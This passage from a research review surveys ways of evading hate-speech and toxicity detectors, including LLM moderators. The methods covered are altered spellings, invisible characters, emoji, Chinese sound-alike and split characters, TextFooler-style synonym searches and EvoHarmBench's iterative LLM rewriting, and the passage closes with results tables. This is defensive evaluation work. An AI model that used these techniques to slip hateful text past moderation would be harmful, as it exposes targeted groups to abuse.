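| Numbers for letters | 0.59–0.61 | 0.00–0.19 |
| Spaces inserted | 0.75 | 0.04–0.43 |
| Spaces deleted | 0.54–0.56 | 0.00–0.01 |
| 10–50 common words added | 0.48–0.50 | 0.04–0.64 |

Deleting the spaces made the word-based models fail because it turned each comment into one long unknown word. The character-based models' performance fell far less. Padding hurt the character-based models most because it leaves the insult intact, so their tolerance for odd spelling does not help.

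Adding harmless words to hateful tweets barely affected one word-based model. Its training data had a separate and very large class of tweets that were offensive but not hateful. Harmless words did not make a hateful tweet more similar to the tweets in that class, so they did little to change the model's label.

These models predate BERT. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested BERT and other newer models against a sender who never sees the models' scores. They used a separate public collection of comments to list the 50,000 tokens most strongly associated with toxicity. When a listed token appeared in a test comment, they scrambled its inner letters, inserted look-alike characters or substituted a similar-looking word. They also padded the comments by repeating harmless phrases already in them.

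Disguising words cut BERT's recall from 0.91 to 0.60 on Wikipedia comments and from 0.72 to 0.34 on tweets. Two other neural models lost between 36% and 46% of their recall. An attacker could therefore greatly reduce a detector's recall without having access to it, by using public data to choose which words to disguise.

Altered letters did most of the damage, cutting BERT's recall on the Wikipedia comments by 33% on their own, while padding alone cut it by less than 4%. Kurita and colleagues explain that altered letters remove the evidence of toxicity, whereas padding only dilutes it. Padding did much more harm in the 2018 experiment, but that experiment added up to 50 unrelated words, which is stronger padding than the phrase Kurita and colleagues repeated from the same comment. BERT may also be better at ignoring padding.

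Ten people rated 200 of the comments, half of them toxic, and no one saw both versions of the same comment. The original received a higher toxicity rating than the altered version in 14% of cases, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that readers still recognized most of the insults after they were altered. But the harmless half of the sample had little toxicity to lose, so the share of toxic comments that became less toxic may be higher than 14%.

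### Invisible characters

Some characters have no width and are invisible to readers. Software uses them to control how text joins or breaks, but a sender can insert any number of them without making a message harder to read. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) put these characters inside the negative words of 1,094 hateful tweets and sent the tweets to 12 language services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

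The characters affected 11 of the 12 services, eight of them severely. The median negativity score from Microsoft's sentiment analyser fell from 0.95 to 0.05. In a separate example, Google Translate turned an English threat into the Italian for "I love you". A moderator who relies on machine translation could therefore unknowingly approve a threat.

The two toxicity detectors in the test were much less affected. Even with an invisible character between every two letters of the negative words, Perspective's median score fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and that of Microsoft's Content Moderator fell from 0.99 to 0.86. At least half of the tweets would still have exceeded a threshold of 0.8.

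Pajola and Conti suspect that both detectors work on characters and can handle unrecognised ones, perhaps by discarding them. Results from their own test models are consistent with this. A character-based model that discarded unknown characters was unaffected, while word-based models classified about 37% of negative tweets as positive, up from 6–7%.

A site can undo this attack by deleting the invisible characters before it scores a text. Ordinary English doesn't need them, but Persian spelling and some compound emoji do, so a site with an international audience has to be more selective about which ones it deletes.

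### AutoMod's spelling test

Simple changes to text still evaded moderation on a major platform about eight years after the first attack on Perspective. To audit Twitch's AutoMod, Shukla and colleagues chose 50 sensitive words and phrases and had GPT-4o write seven sentences for each, one using the ordinary spelling and six using altered versions.

| Version of the word or phrase | Sentences AutoMod blocked |
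|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | 100% |
| Sound-alike spelling | 42% |
| Added spaces | 22% |
| Added punctuation | 20% |
| Several changes combined | 14% |
| Asterisks for some letters | 4% |
| Reversed letters | 0% |

Each row has 50 sentences, so the gap between spaces and punctuation is a single sentence. The 0% for reversed letters is less alarming than it looks, because few people would decode a reversed word in a fast-moving chat. The 4% for asterisks is more serious, because readers still recognise offensive words written that way, which is why newspapers print them with asterisks.

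AutoMod caught some very frequent slurs in every form except the reversed one. Twitch may have listed the common variants of those words or trained AutoMod on them. With either method, AutoMod could still miss variants of less notorious words.

The test measured whether AutoMod recognised sensitive words, which did not necessarily appear in hateful sentences. Its results are most relevant to hate that uses slurs. People who express hate without slurs have less need to disguise it, because AutoMod missed most of the implied hate in the main audit.

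### Emoji

An emoji can replace a word, leaving no letters for a detector to match. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) contains 3,930 short test sentences covering seven uses of emoji. Many appear in matched versions, one with an emoji, one with the equivalent word, and one with a friendly meaning.

Perspective correctly flagged 98% of one set of hateful sentences when they named the target group in words. It flagged 14% when an emoji stood for the group, and none when emoji replaced both the group and either the threatening verb or the insulting description.

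Replacing only the verb with an emoji seemed to make little difference, as Perspective still flagged 94% of the threats. But it also wrongly flagged 80% of the matched sentences, which used a friendly emoji instead to say something kind about the same groups. Its scores apparently depended on the group's name and not on the emoji.

Much of the problem comes from a lack of similar examples in the training data. A research model trained on few emoji had an F1 score of 0.49 on difficult emoji sentences, and one round of retraining with about 2,000 examples raised the score to 0.77. Kirk and colleagues first published their results in 2021, so the Perspective figures may not apply to the byte-based model that Lees and colleagues described in 2022.

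### Chinese and the newest language models

A misspelled English word is usually not a real word, which gives a detector a sign that something is unusual. Disguised words are harder to detect in Chinese, because many characters share a pronunciation and a writer can replace one with another that sounds the same. For example, the three characters for "person from Henan", a Chinese province, can become three others with the same sound. The detector then receives familiar characters with the wrong meanings.

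In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) attribute the spread of this practice to China's heavy censorship of keywords, and say that experienced users of Chinese social media can easily read the disguised text. They took 4,582 sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced about 30% of the characters in each with sound-alikes. A second version used emoji, chosen for their meaning or, if none fit, for the sound of the word they depict.

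GPT-4o did best. Its macro F1 score fell from 0.796 on the original sentences to 0.727 with sound-alikes and 0.754 with emoji. Three smaller language models, fine-tuned for the task, started at about 0.70 and fell to about 0.67 with sound-alikes and 0.65 with emoji. The language of the instructions could affect the score more than the disguise did. With instructions in English instead of Chinese, GPT-4o scored only 0.621 on the emoji sentences.

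Xiao and colleagues report that a word list's score fell from 0.300 to 0.003 when the words were altered. A list of exact words would be expected to fail in this way, but neither figure can be a macro F1 score on a balanced test, where a program that flags nothing gets 0.33.

The researchers also tried adding pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters. The original and disguised sentences have nearly the same pinyin, so adding it should have exposed the sound-alikes. With Chinese instructions, the three smaller models did worse. GPT-4o improved slightly on the disguised sentences, from 0.727 to 0.741, but fell from 0.796 to 0.763 on the originals. Although pinyin removes the disguise, it adds ambiguity by making unrelated words look alike.

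GPT-4o sometimes labelled a sentence correctly but misinterpreted it. It called one disguised sentence offensive but misread part of it as a reference to domestic violence. In another case, it took an insult for overweight women literally, as the name of a chocolate egg with a toy inside. The researchers had not altered that word, which is ordinary slang, so some of the errors would have occurred without any disguise.

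Writers can also split Chinese characters into their parts. For example, 加 ("add") combines 力 ("strength") and 口 ("mouth"). Typing the two parts side by side, or using Japanese letters of almost the same shape, produces what looks like a slightly wide version of the original. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 recent models on such text, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They compared the models' decisions on each altered text with their decisions on the original, for a total of 176,916 pairs.

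On average, the alterations raised by 6.1 percentage points the share of harmful texts that the models missed. They also raised by 4.7 points the share of harmless or unclear texts that the models flagged. Altering the words that made a text harmful, such as the insult or the name of the group, hurt the models' performance more than altering the words around them, and altering both hurt it the most.

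After the texts were altered, the models still correctly classified only 75.7% of those they had originally got right. Overall accuracy fell by 5.0 points, a smaller drop, because many other decisions changed from wrong to right. A sender who tries several disguises therefore has a better chance of evading detection than the fall in accuracy suggests.

The drop is still far smaller than AutoMod's, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. AutoMod had blocked every unaltered sentence in its test, and the languages and alterations were different. The newer test may also have helped the models by requiring them to write down the visible text and the intended message as well as their judgement, and some instructions warned that the writing might be disguised. Models might do worse in a moderation system that requires only a judgement.

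### When readers lose the message too

Disguised text has to stay readable, which limits how many characters can be altered. Xiao and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters because higher proportions made the sentences hard to understand. Wang and colleagues show the same limit with a four-character phrase meaning "narrow-minded", which is still legible when some of its characters are split, but which readers struggle to identify when all of them are.

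The benchmark includes only alterations from which a person could still recognise the original character. Two annotators identified 99% of the altered characters without context, which confirms that the characters were legible. However, identifying characters one at a time is easier than reading a whole disguised sentence in a busy comment thread.

The annotators usually preferred the versions built from foreign look-alike letters to those split into Chinese components. In typed text, the look-alikes were also particularly hard for the models, so a disguise that is harder for a detector is not always harder for a person.

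Some readers will work harder than others to decode disguised text. Members of a hostile forum may enjoy decoding a message and already know the usual replacements. The target of a raid lacks that practice, and an insult fails if the target can't read it. Messages meant to hurt someone outside the group therefore can't be disguised as heavily as messages between members.

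## Word substitution and paraphrase found by automated search

Sites can check for misspelled or split words because they look odd, but an ordinary synonym doesn't stand out. Finding a synonym that evades a detector is hard to do by hand, because the sender doesn't know which words the detector relies on. Several published attacks automate the search by sending the detector many versions of a text and using the resulting scores to choose the next change.

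### How the search works

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented one of the most widely used of these programs, TextFooler. An altered text has to meet two conditions. If f(x) is the label the detector gives the original text x, and x′ is the altered version, then

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and sim(x, x′) ≥ ε.

The first condition requires the label to change. The second limits how much the meaning can change, where sim is a similarity score and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. To calculate sim, a separate language model turns each text into a long list of numbers and measures how alike the two lists are. This check is automated and can be wrong about whether the meaning has survived.

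TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how far the detector's score falls. It ranks the words by this drop, leaving out function words such as "the". Starting with the top-ranked word, it collects near-synonyms, discards those that are a different part of speech or change the sentence too much, and scores the rest. If any replacements change the label, it keeps whichever of them is closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the score most and moves on to the next word.

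Suppose a detector labels a text hateful at 0.50 or above and gives "Lazy Varnians ruin every town" a score of 0.86. The search might go as follows, with invented scores:

| Change | Text the detector receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lazy Varnians ruin every town | 0.86 |
| Delete "ruin" | Lazy Varnians every town | 0.52 |
| Delete "lazy" | Varnians ruin every town | 0.61 |
| Delete "Varnians" | Lazy ruin every town | 0.66 |
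| Delete "town" | Lazy Varnians ruin every | 0.84 |
| Replace "ruin" with "wreck" | Lazy Varnians wreck every town | 0.81 |
| Replace "ruin" with "spoil" | Lazy Varnians spoil every town | 0.63 |
| Also replace "lazy" with "idle" | Idle Varnians spoil every town | 0.47 |

The program replaces "ruin" first because deleting it lowers the score most. Substituting "spoil" doesn't change the label, so the program keeps "spoil" and replaces "lazy" with "idle". This takes the score below 0.50, and the search ends with a slightly milder sentence that is still an insult. Replacing "lazy" with "relaxed" might have lowered the score further, but it would have removed half the insult. The attack would still count as a success if the similarity check accepted "relaxed".

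Most of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 12%. When they changed the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68%.

This search needs only black-box access, but that access must include scores. Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint return a score for every request. Someone who posts on a social network usually learns only whether the post appeared, which makes it much harder to tell whether a change has helped.

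### Five attacks on three detectors

In HateBench, Shen and colleagues ran TextFooler and four other attacks on 120 machine-written texts that all three target detectors had flagged. DeepWordBug misspells the most influential words, and TextBugger mixes typing errors with synonyms. PWWS replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The paraphrase attack uses a small language model, BLOOMZ-3B, to rewrite the whole text. The table gives each attack's success rate, with the average number of queries per text in brackets.

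| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI's endpoint | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 78.2% (126) | 72.8% (100) | 75.8% (82) |
| TextBugger | 84.9% (194) | 83.3% (137) | 78.3% (131) |
| PWWS | 93.3% (504) | 90.3% (456) | 88.3% (457) |
| TextFooler | 96.6% (329) | 97.4% (222) | 97.5% (207) |
| Paraphrase | 82.4% (19) | 93.9% (11) | 83.3% (17) |

TextFooler had the highest success rate against every detector while changing only 11–12% of the words. It took 38 seconds per text against Perspective and about a minute against OpenAI's endpoint. It used most of its queries to find the words that most influenced the detector's output. This produces hundreds of nearly identical requests, which a provider could monitor for.

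Shen and colleagues' instructions for reproducing their work recommend attacking only TweetHate, to spare the commercial services. Becker and colleagues also attacked Perspective and OpenAI's newer moderation model. On the original 120 texts, most of the success rates that they could compare directly were within one percentage point of the published ones. On a new sample of 120 texts, the rates averaged about six points lower.

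Becker and colleagues suspect that the original sample was too easy. Shen and colleagues selected texts that OpenAI's endpoint flagged at a threshold of 0.055, but used a threshold of 0.37 to decide whether an attack on the endpoint had worked. Six of the 120 texts therefore counted as harmless before any attack.

The published figures suggest that these six texts had little effect on the results. All five success rates for OpenAI's endpoint match a whole number of texts out of 114, and four of them can't be produced with 120 texts, so the attack program apparently skipped the six. The mismatch also didn't affect the thresholds for Perspective or TweetHate. Chance differences between two small samples could explain much of the gap, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the lower rates are more typical, TextFooler would still succeed about nine times in ten. OpenAI's newer model resisted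 the attacks only slightly better than the old one.

### Whether the altered texts were still hateful

Three HateBench researchers checked whether the altered texts were still as hateful as the originals. They reviewed 30 altered texts for each combination of attack and detector, 450 in all, and counted a text as equally hateful if it was still hateful and still aimed at the same group.

For TextFooler against Perspective, 73.3% of the checked versions passed. Multiplying the success rate by this share, 0.966 × 0.733, gives about 0.71. In other words, the attack turned roughly 71% of the original texts into versions that got past Perspective and were still equally hateful. The same calculation gives these estimates for the other attacks:

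| Attack | Perspective | OpenAI's endpoint | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 59% | 64% | 61% |
| TextBugger | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| PWWS | 67% | 75% | 68% |
| TextFooler | 71% | 90% | 84% |
| Paraphrase | 29% | 42% | 33% |
| TextFooler, identity words protected | 81% | 92% | 95% |

These estimates are rough because each human check covered at most 30 texts. A result of 73.3% from 30 texts is compatible with a true share between about 56% and 86%. That range puts the estimate for TextFooler against Perspective between 54% and 83%, so its one-point difference from TextBugger could easily be due to chance. The calculation also assumes that the checked versions were typical of those that got past the classifier.

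Paraphrase had a success rate of 82.4% against Perspective, but only 34.8% of the checked versions were equally hateful. Multiplying the two rates gives about 29%, a drop too large to be an accident of sampling. When Becker and colleagues checked ten paraphrases aimed at Perspective, five no longer targeted the same group and four were no longer hateful, so a detector that passes such texts may well be right. These figures are a poor guide to what paraphrasing can do in general, because BLOOMZ-3B is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might preserve more of the insult or refuse to rewrite it.

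The word-based attacks mostly failed the human check because they changed whom the sentence was about. Identity words strongly influence these detectors' scores, so the search often changes them first. Replacing "Varnians" with "visitors" lowers the score, but the sentence no longer attacks Varnians.

Shen and colleagues therefore ran TextFooler again without letting it change identity words. Its success rate against Perspective fell from 96.6% to 85.2%, but the share of versions that stayed equally hateful rose from 73.3% to 95.4%. The estimated share of attempts that both evade Perspective and stay equally hateful rises to 0.852 × 0.954, or about 81%, and the estimates for the other two detectors also rise. The restricted attack probably gets more hate through despite its lower success rate.

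### How much change in meaning is too much

Researchers had argued about the meaning of altered texts before anyone applied TextFooler to hate speech. Jin and colleagues asked people whether altered film reviews were similar to the originals, and the answers averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. People also agreed in 92% of cases on whether a review was positive or negative.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected to asking people whether two texts are similar, because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words matter. The researchers instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler's versions averaged 3.28. One version changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly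 sappy motorbike".

They then tightened the similarity limits until people agreed, on average, that the substitutions preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, uses the same search as TextFooler but had a success rate of 5–15% on five collections of texts, compared with 85–95% for TextFooler. The limit on how far each replacement word could differ from the original word mattered most. Without it, the success rate rose to 53–87%.

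Dictionaries of synonyms don't solve the problem, because most words have several senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common substitution methods produce many replacements that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Methods that use WordNet, for example, ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses. This may be why PWWS did worse in HateBench's human check than the other three attacks that change individual words or letters. TextFooler makes similar mistakes. In one example that Jin and colleagues report, it changed "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money".

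The success rates of 5–15% should not be applied directly to hate speech, because Morris and colleagues tested reviews and pairs of sentences, where a small shift in meaning can make the original label wrong. An insult can change a good deal and still be an insult, as when "idle" replaces "lazy", and bad grammar does not stop it from working in a live chat. Morris and colleagues note that the right limits depend on the situation. For a hateful message, the relevant test is whether readers still recognise an attack on the same group. HateBench's small human check measured this more directly than a similarity score can.

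*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) tested the stricter attack, TFAdjusted, on detectors that its researchers had strengthened against attacks. TFAdjusted succeeded 15–21% of the time against three of them, while another search attack, ExplainDrive, succeeded 20–35% of the time. Strictly limiting how much an attack can change a text's meaning therefore reduces successful attacks but doesn't eliminate them, even against detectors with extra protection.

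### ToxicTrap

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2024) describes ToxicTrap, a family of attacks that Amazon researchers designed for toxicity detectors. ToxicTrap ranks and replaces words much as TextFooler does, but an attack succeeds only if the detector changes its label to harmless. TextFooler accepts any change of label, so if a detector labels hateful and offensive text separately, a change from hateful to offensive would count, although a site might still block the post.

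This is harder against a multilabel detector, which applies separate labels for insults, threats, obscenity and so on, because ToxicTrap has to remove every toxic label and trigger the harmless one. It still succeeded on 98.75% of the texts it attacked, compared with 99.3% against a two-label detector trained on the same collection of Wikipedia comments. Those rates are for a version that combines synonyms with altered letters. With synonyms alone, the rates were 95.9% and 96.8%, respectively.

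As in HateBench, the researchers attacked only texts the detector had already caught. The multilabel detector had caught 65% of the toxic comments in the test set. If users altered all of those with ToxicTrap, the detector's recall would fall to less than 1%.

ToxicTrap succeeded less often against a third detector, which was trained on tweets. It fooled this detector on 72% of the texts, which would cut recall from 97% to 27%. One likely reason is that about 83% of the training tweets were offensive or hateful. The detector may have learned to treat tweets as offensive by default, in which case weakening one insult would not be enough to make a tweet look harmless.

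The result also depended on how many queries the attacker was willing to make. A beam search, which develops several promising versions of a text at once instead of only the best, raised the success rate on tweets to 90%, but needed about 440 queries per text, compared with 48 for the simpler search. A detector that resists one search may therefore still fail against one that makes more queries.

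ToxicTrap's published examples, like TextFooler's, do not always preserve the original meaning. One tweet used a vulgar adjective to complain about a band's arena tour. One version of the attack replaced the adjective with "lousy", which keeps the complaint, and another replaced it with "wild", which could pass for praise. Both counted as successes. "Wild" came from a BERT model that suggests words to fill a gap. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) had already criticised attacks that use such suggestions without checking how similar they are to the original word, because a word can fit the sentence and mean something else.

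*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, later measured how often this happens. It used 25 attacks, 20 of them variants of ToxicTrap, to generate 936,742 altered texts. People judged 88.5% of a sample of 200 still toxic and 79.6% natural enough for a person to have written. In one failure, an attack changed the "incompetent idiots" running a city to "capable geeks".

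If the 88.5% rate also holds for the multilabel attack, that attack's success rate falls from 98.75% to about 87%. This correction is smaller than the one for TextFooler against Perspective, partly because the test was easier to pass. "Toxic" in this study covers sexual content and threats as well as hate, and a text could pass without attacking the original target.

After automatic filtering, Zhu and colleagues kept only 28% of the altered texts. This figure greatly understates how well the attacks worked, because almost half of the texts were exact duplicates. The final filter checked for toxicity, and judging by human ratings before and after it, most of the texts it removed were probably still toxic.

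### From altered texts to campaigns

An attacker can also run the search on an imitation of the detector and send the real one only the finished texts. Shen and colleagues found that this made the search 13 to 21 times faster, but only about 21–51% of the resulting texts got past the real detector.

Zhu and colleagues prepared the texts in their filtered collection against their own detectors, so the collection also measures how well such texts evade other detectors. OpenAI's endpoint missed 22% of the altered Wikipedia comments and 36% of the altered tweets. Llama Guard missed 77% and 67%, respectively. Some of these texts would have passed unaltered, so the attacks did not cause every miss.

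NeMo Guardrails, which used GPT-3.5 as its moderator in this test, missed only 9% and 7%. But it also flagged 60% of the harmless comments and 50% of the harmless tweets that the researchers had altered to look toxic. Its low miss rate may come as much from flagging anything suspicious as from recognizing the disguised insults.

Shen and colleagues call their experiments "LLM-driven hate campaigns", but the detectors scored each text separately, and the experiments included no accounts, posting times or audience. The 97% success rate therefore does not measure whether a platform would recognise a campaign.

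The query counts give some idea of how much work a campaign would take. Suppose the people attacking the Varnian journalist start with 500 different messages that Perspective would catch. At HateBench's average of 329 queries each, TextFooler would send about 165,000 queries and take more than five hours if it handled one text at a time. By the rough estimate above, about 355 of the messages would get through and be as hateful as before. The attackers could avoid nearly all of that work by posting one successful version from 500 accounts, but a platform can match identical copies more easily.

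## From fixed test sets to tests that adapt to the detector

TextFooler changes one word after another until the detector's label changes, but most tests of hate speech detectors use a fixed set of texts. Researchers collect the texts, run each detector over them once and count the errors. This makes detectors easy to compare, but on a real site, someone whose post disappears can edit it and try again. Test designers have gradually moved closer to that situation. They began with fixed texts aimed at known weaknesses, then asked people to write new texts to fool a particular model, and have recently built programs that keep rewriting a text in response to a moderator's decisions.

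### Functional tests

Developers usually train a detector on part of their labelled data and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so a detector that has learned a faulty rule, such as "any text with this slur is hateful", can still score well because the rule also works on the test part. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses functional testing, a method from software engineering in which the tester lists what a program should be able to do and checks each item separately.

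They drew up their list by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. This produced 59 candidates, of which they kept 29. They dropped anything that people disagree about, such as whether a joke is hateful, and anything that depends on context outside a single text, which rules out campaigns.

Eighteen of the tests contain hateful text, such as threats, hate phrased as a question and altered spellings. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it, as "I love Varnians" resembles "I hate Varnians". The researchers made most cases by filling a blank in a template with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators judged each of 3,901 cases. If fewer than four agreed with a case's intended label, the researchers removed that case and all others from the same template,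 which left 3,728.

In December 2020, Perspective's score for identity attacks, with a threshold of 0.5, gave the right label for 76.6% of the cases. That is less impressive than it sounds. About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would be right 69% of the time, and the two BERT models in the study did worse than that. Perspective flagged 89.5% of the hateful cases but also more than half of the harmless ones. The results of individual tests locate the problem:

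| Test | Right label | Perspective's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats | Hateful | 100% |
| Implied insults | Hateful | 85% |
| Words with missing letters | Hateful | 74% |
| Neutral statements about a group | Harmless | 84% |
| Slurs reclaimed by the targeted group | Harmless | 28% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | Harmless | 16% |
| Negated hate ("No Varnian deserves to die") | Harmless | 4% |

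Hosseini and colleagues noticed in 2017 that adding "not" barely changed Perspective's scores. HateCheck later measured this weakness and found that Perspective got about five of 133 cases right. Perspective also made errors on quoted hate. If someone had defended the Varnian journalist during a raid by quoting an attack and condemning it, Perspective would have flagged such a defence about five times in six.

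A test can reveal a weakness in a detector, but passing it shows only that the weakness did not appear in the test sentences, which average nine words. Röttger and colleagues warn against treating a good result as proof of general ability. The tests also vary by language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has 27 tests for each of its ten languages except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent.

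### Test cases written by a language model

Templated test cases use the same wording for every group, whereas real hate uses different stereotypes for different groups. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write more varied cases for 24 of the 29 tests, leaving out those on spelling. A second language model then checked whether each text fitted its label and its test. For example, it discarded texts containing obscenities from the test on implied insults. It kept 4,731 of 5,874 texts.

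People checked the texts about trans people and those that targeted no protected group. Of the texts that passed the filter, 93% had the intended hateful or harmless label, and an expert judged that 89% suited the test they were written for. With that many faulty cases, a gap of a few points between two detectors may not reflect a real difference between them.

The new cases revealed errors that the template tests had missed. HateBERT, an encoder model fine-tuned here to recognise offensive language, did worse on the new cases in 10 of the 13 tests of hateful text. The gap reached about 30 percentage points for hate phrased as a question. HateBERT had scored above 90% on most of the simplest template tests, but it often missed the versions GPT-3.5 generated, many of which contained no slurs or profanity.

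For harmless text, the result was mostly reversed, with HateBERT doing worse on the old templates in 7 of 11 tests. One reason may be that GPT-3.5 wrote some of these cases badly. Its example for the test on reclaimed slurs, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur that a detector could misclassify.

### People who write to fool the current model

Functional tests cover only weaknesses that somebody has already thought of. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) paid 20 trained annotators to find new ones. The annotators typed hateful and harmless texts into a web page and saw immediately whether the current detector classified them correctly. After each round, the researchers retrained the detector with the new texts, and the annotators started again on the improved version. After four rounds they had 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful. This collection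 is known as DynaHate, and AutoMod later caught 41% of its hateful messages.

The first detector was RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on about 469,000 texts from 11 public collections. From the second round on, half of the new texts were copies of other texts with a small edit that reversed the correct label, such as replacing "Varnians" with "the local council". Such pairs make it harder for a detector to rely on the words around the target. In the last two rounds, the annotators based their texts on material from real hate sites.

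| Round | Error rate, all texts | Hateful texts | Harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The overall error rate halved, but after the second round the gains came entirely from harmless texts. The detector missed slightly more of the hateful texts in round four than in round two. It may still have been improving, since the annotators were also gaining experience and had moved on to more realistic material. The large drop in the error rate after round one is also hard to interpret. Only the later rounds included the small edits, which the annotators wrote without live feedback, so the later texts may have been less precisely aimed at the detector.

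Implied hostility fooled the detectors 46% of the time on average and threats 18%, which matches what the commercial audits found on other collections.

The detectors also learned the habits of the people who wrote the texts. When Vidgen and colleagues tested a round-two model on texts from annotators it had not trained on, its performance dropped substantially, so they took about half of each test set from such annotators. The final model's macro F1 was 0.92 on the round-one test set and 0.76 on the round-four set.

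Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the last. But the two projects were not fully independent, because they shared two researchers and the annotators received a list of known weaknesses resembling HateCheck's before round two. A small experiment in *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) suggests how much this matters. A small encoder trained on DynaHate had a macro F1 of 0.845 on HateCheck. The same encoder scored 0.273 after training on ordinary social media comments and 0.334 after training on posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network. No other pairing of training and test collections gave good results. Training on texts written to fool detectors evidently helps with other texts written to probe them, but that doesn't mean it helps with ordinary posts.

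### What a high score on an old test means

DynaHate became a fixed test set as soon as it was published. Its texts were designed to be difficult for detectors from 2020, and newer models classify them much more accurately. In the October 2026 comparison by Paschalides and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a macro F1 of 0.897 on DynaHate and 0.976 on HateCheck.

The same model scored 0.776 on the posts from Twitter and Gab but only 0.682 on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Some of this gap comes from the labels, because each collection defines hate differently and people disagree more about real comments than about short, clear test sentences. Some may come from memorization, since HateCheck and DynaHate have been public for years and GPT-6 Sol may have seen them in training. Paschalides and colleagues say that results on HateCheck need to be confirmed on everyday traffic.

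Evidence from such traffic is less encouraging. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* tested GPT-5.1 and older detectors on tweets. It concluded that, in every language studied, fully automated moderation would either remove a lot of harmless text or leave up a substantial share of the hate. The false positives again included tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it.

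A high overall score can also hide complete failure on one test. HateCheck has only 81 cases with reclaimed slurs, so a detector that got all 81 wrong and everything else right would have a macro F1 of 0.974, almost exactly GPT-6 Sol's score. This comparison doesn't show how GPT-6 Sol did on those cases, but it shows why the results for each test matter more than the overall score.

Reclaimed slurs remain a problem for many LLM moderators. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems, with Perspective for comparison, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned judged each post. No system reliably agreed with the community, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. When the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the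 instructions, the models' explanations changed more than their decisions did. Most of these models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

### Rewriting that responds to the moderator

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, automated the contest between writers who disguise harmful text and moderators who try to catch it. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, collected 5,002 Chinese texts that moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms had missed until users reported them. Professional moderators recorded what each text meant and how its writer had disguised it. The five categories, with about 1,000 texts each, are abuse, pornography, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that draws users to outside contacts. The researchers then sorted the texts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 with similar meanings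 and disguises.

The benchmark attacks a whole cluster at a time:

1. A language model rewrites every text in the cluster according to one written strategy.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each rewrite and gives a reason.
3. A language model compares each rewrite with its original and rates from 1 to 5 how recognisable the harmful meaning still is.
4. A language model studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if the cluster's score rises.

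To calculate that score, the program converts the rating r to c = (r − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 1, and sets b to 1 if the moderator passed the rewrite and 0 otherwise. It then averages b × c over the cluster. The published success rate counts a rewrite only if it passed and was rated at least 3 (b = 1 and c ≥ 0.5). A rewrite that passes only because it lost its harmful meaning therefore gets no credit, whereas many harmless paraphrases raised the raw success rates in HateBench.

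The table compares the originals, submitted once without any rewriting, with the rewrites after twelve rounds. The last column covers abuse alone.

| Moderator | Originals missed | Success after 12 rounds | Abuse only, after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
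| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

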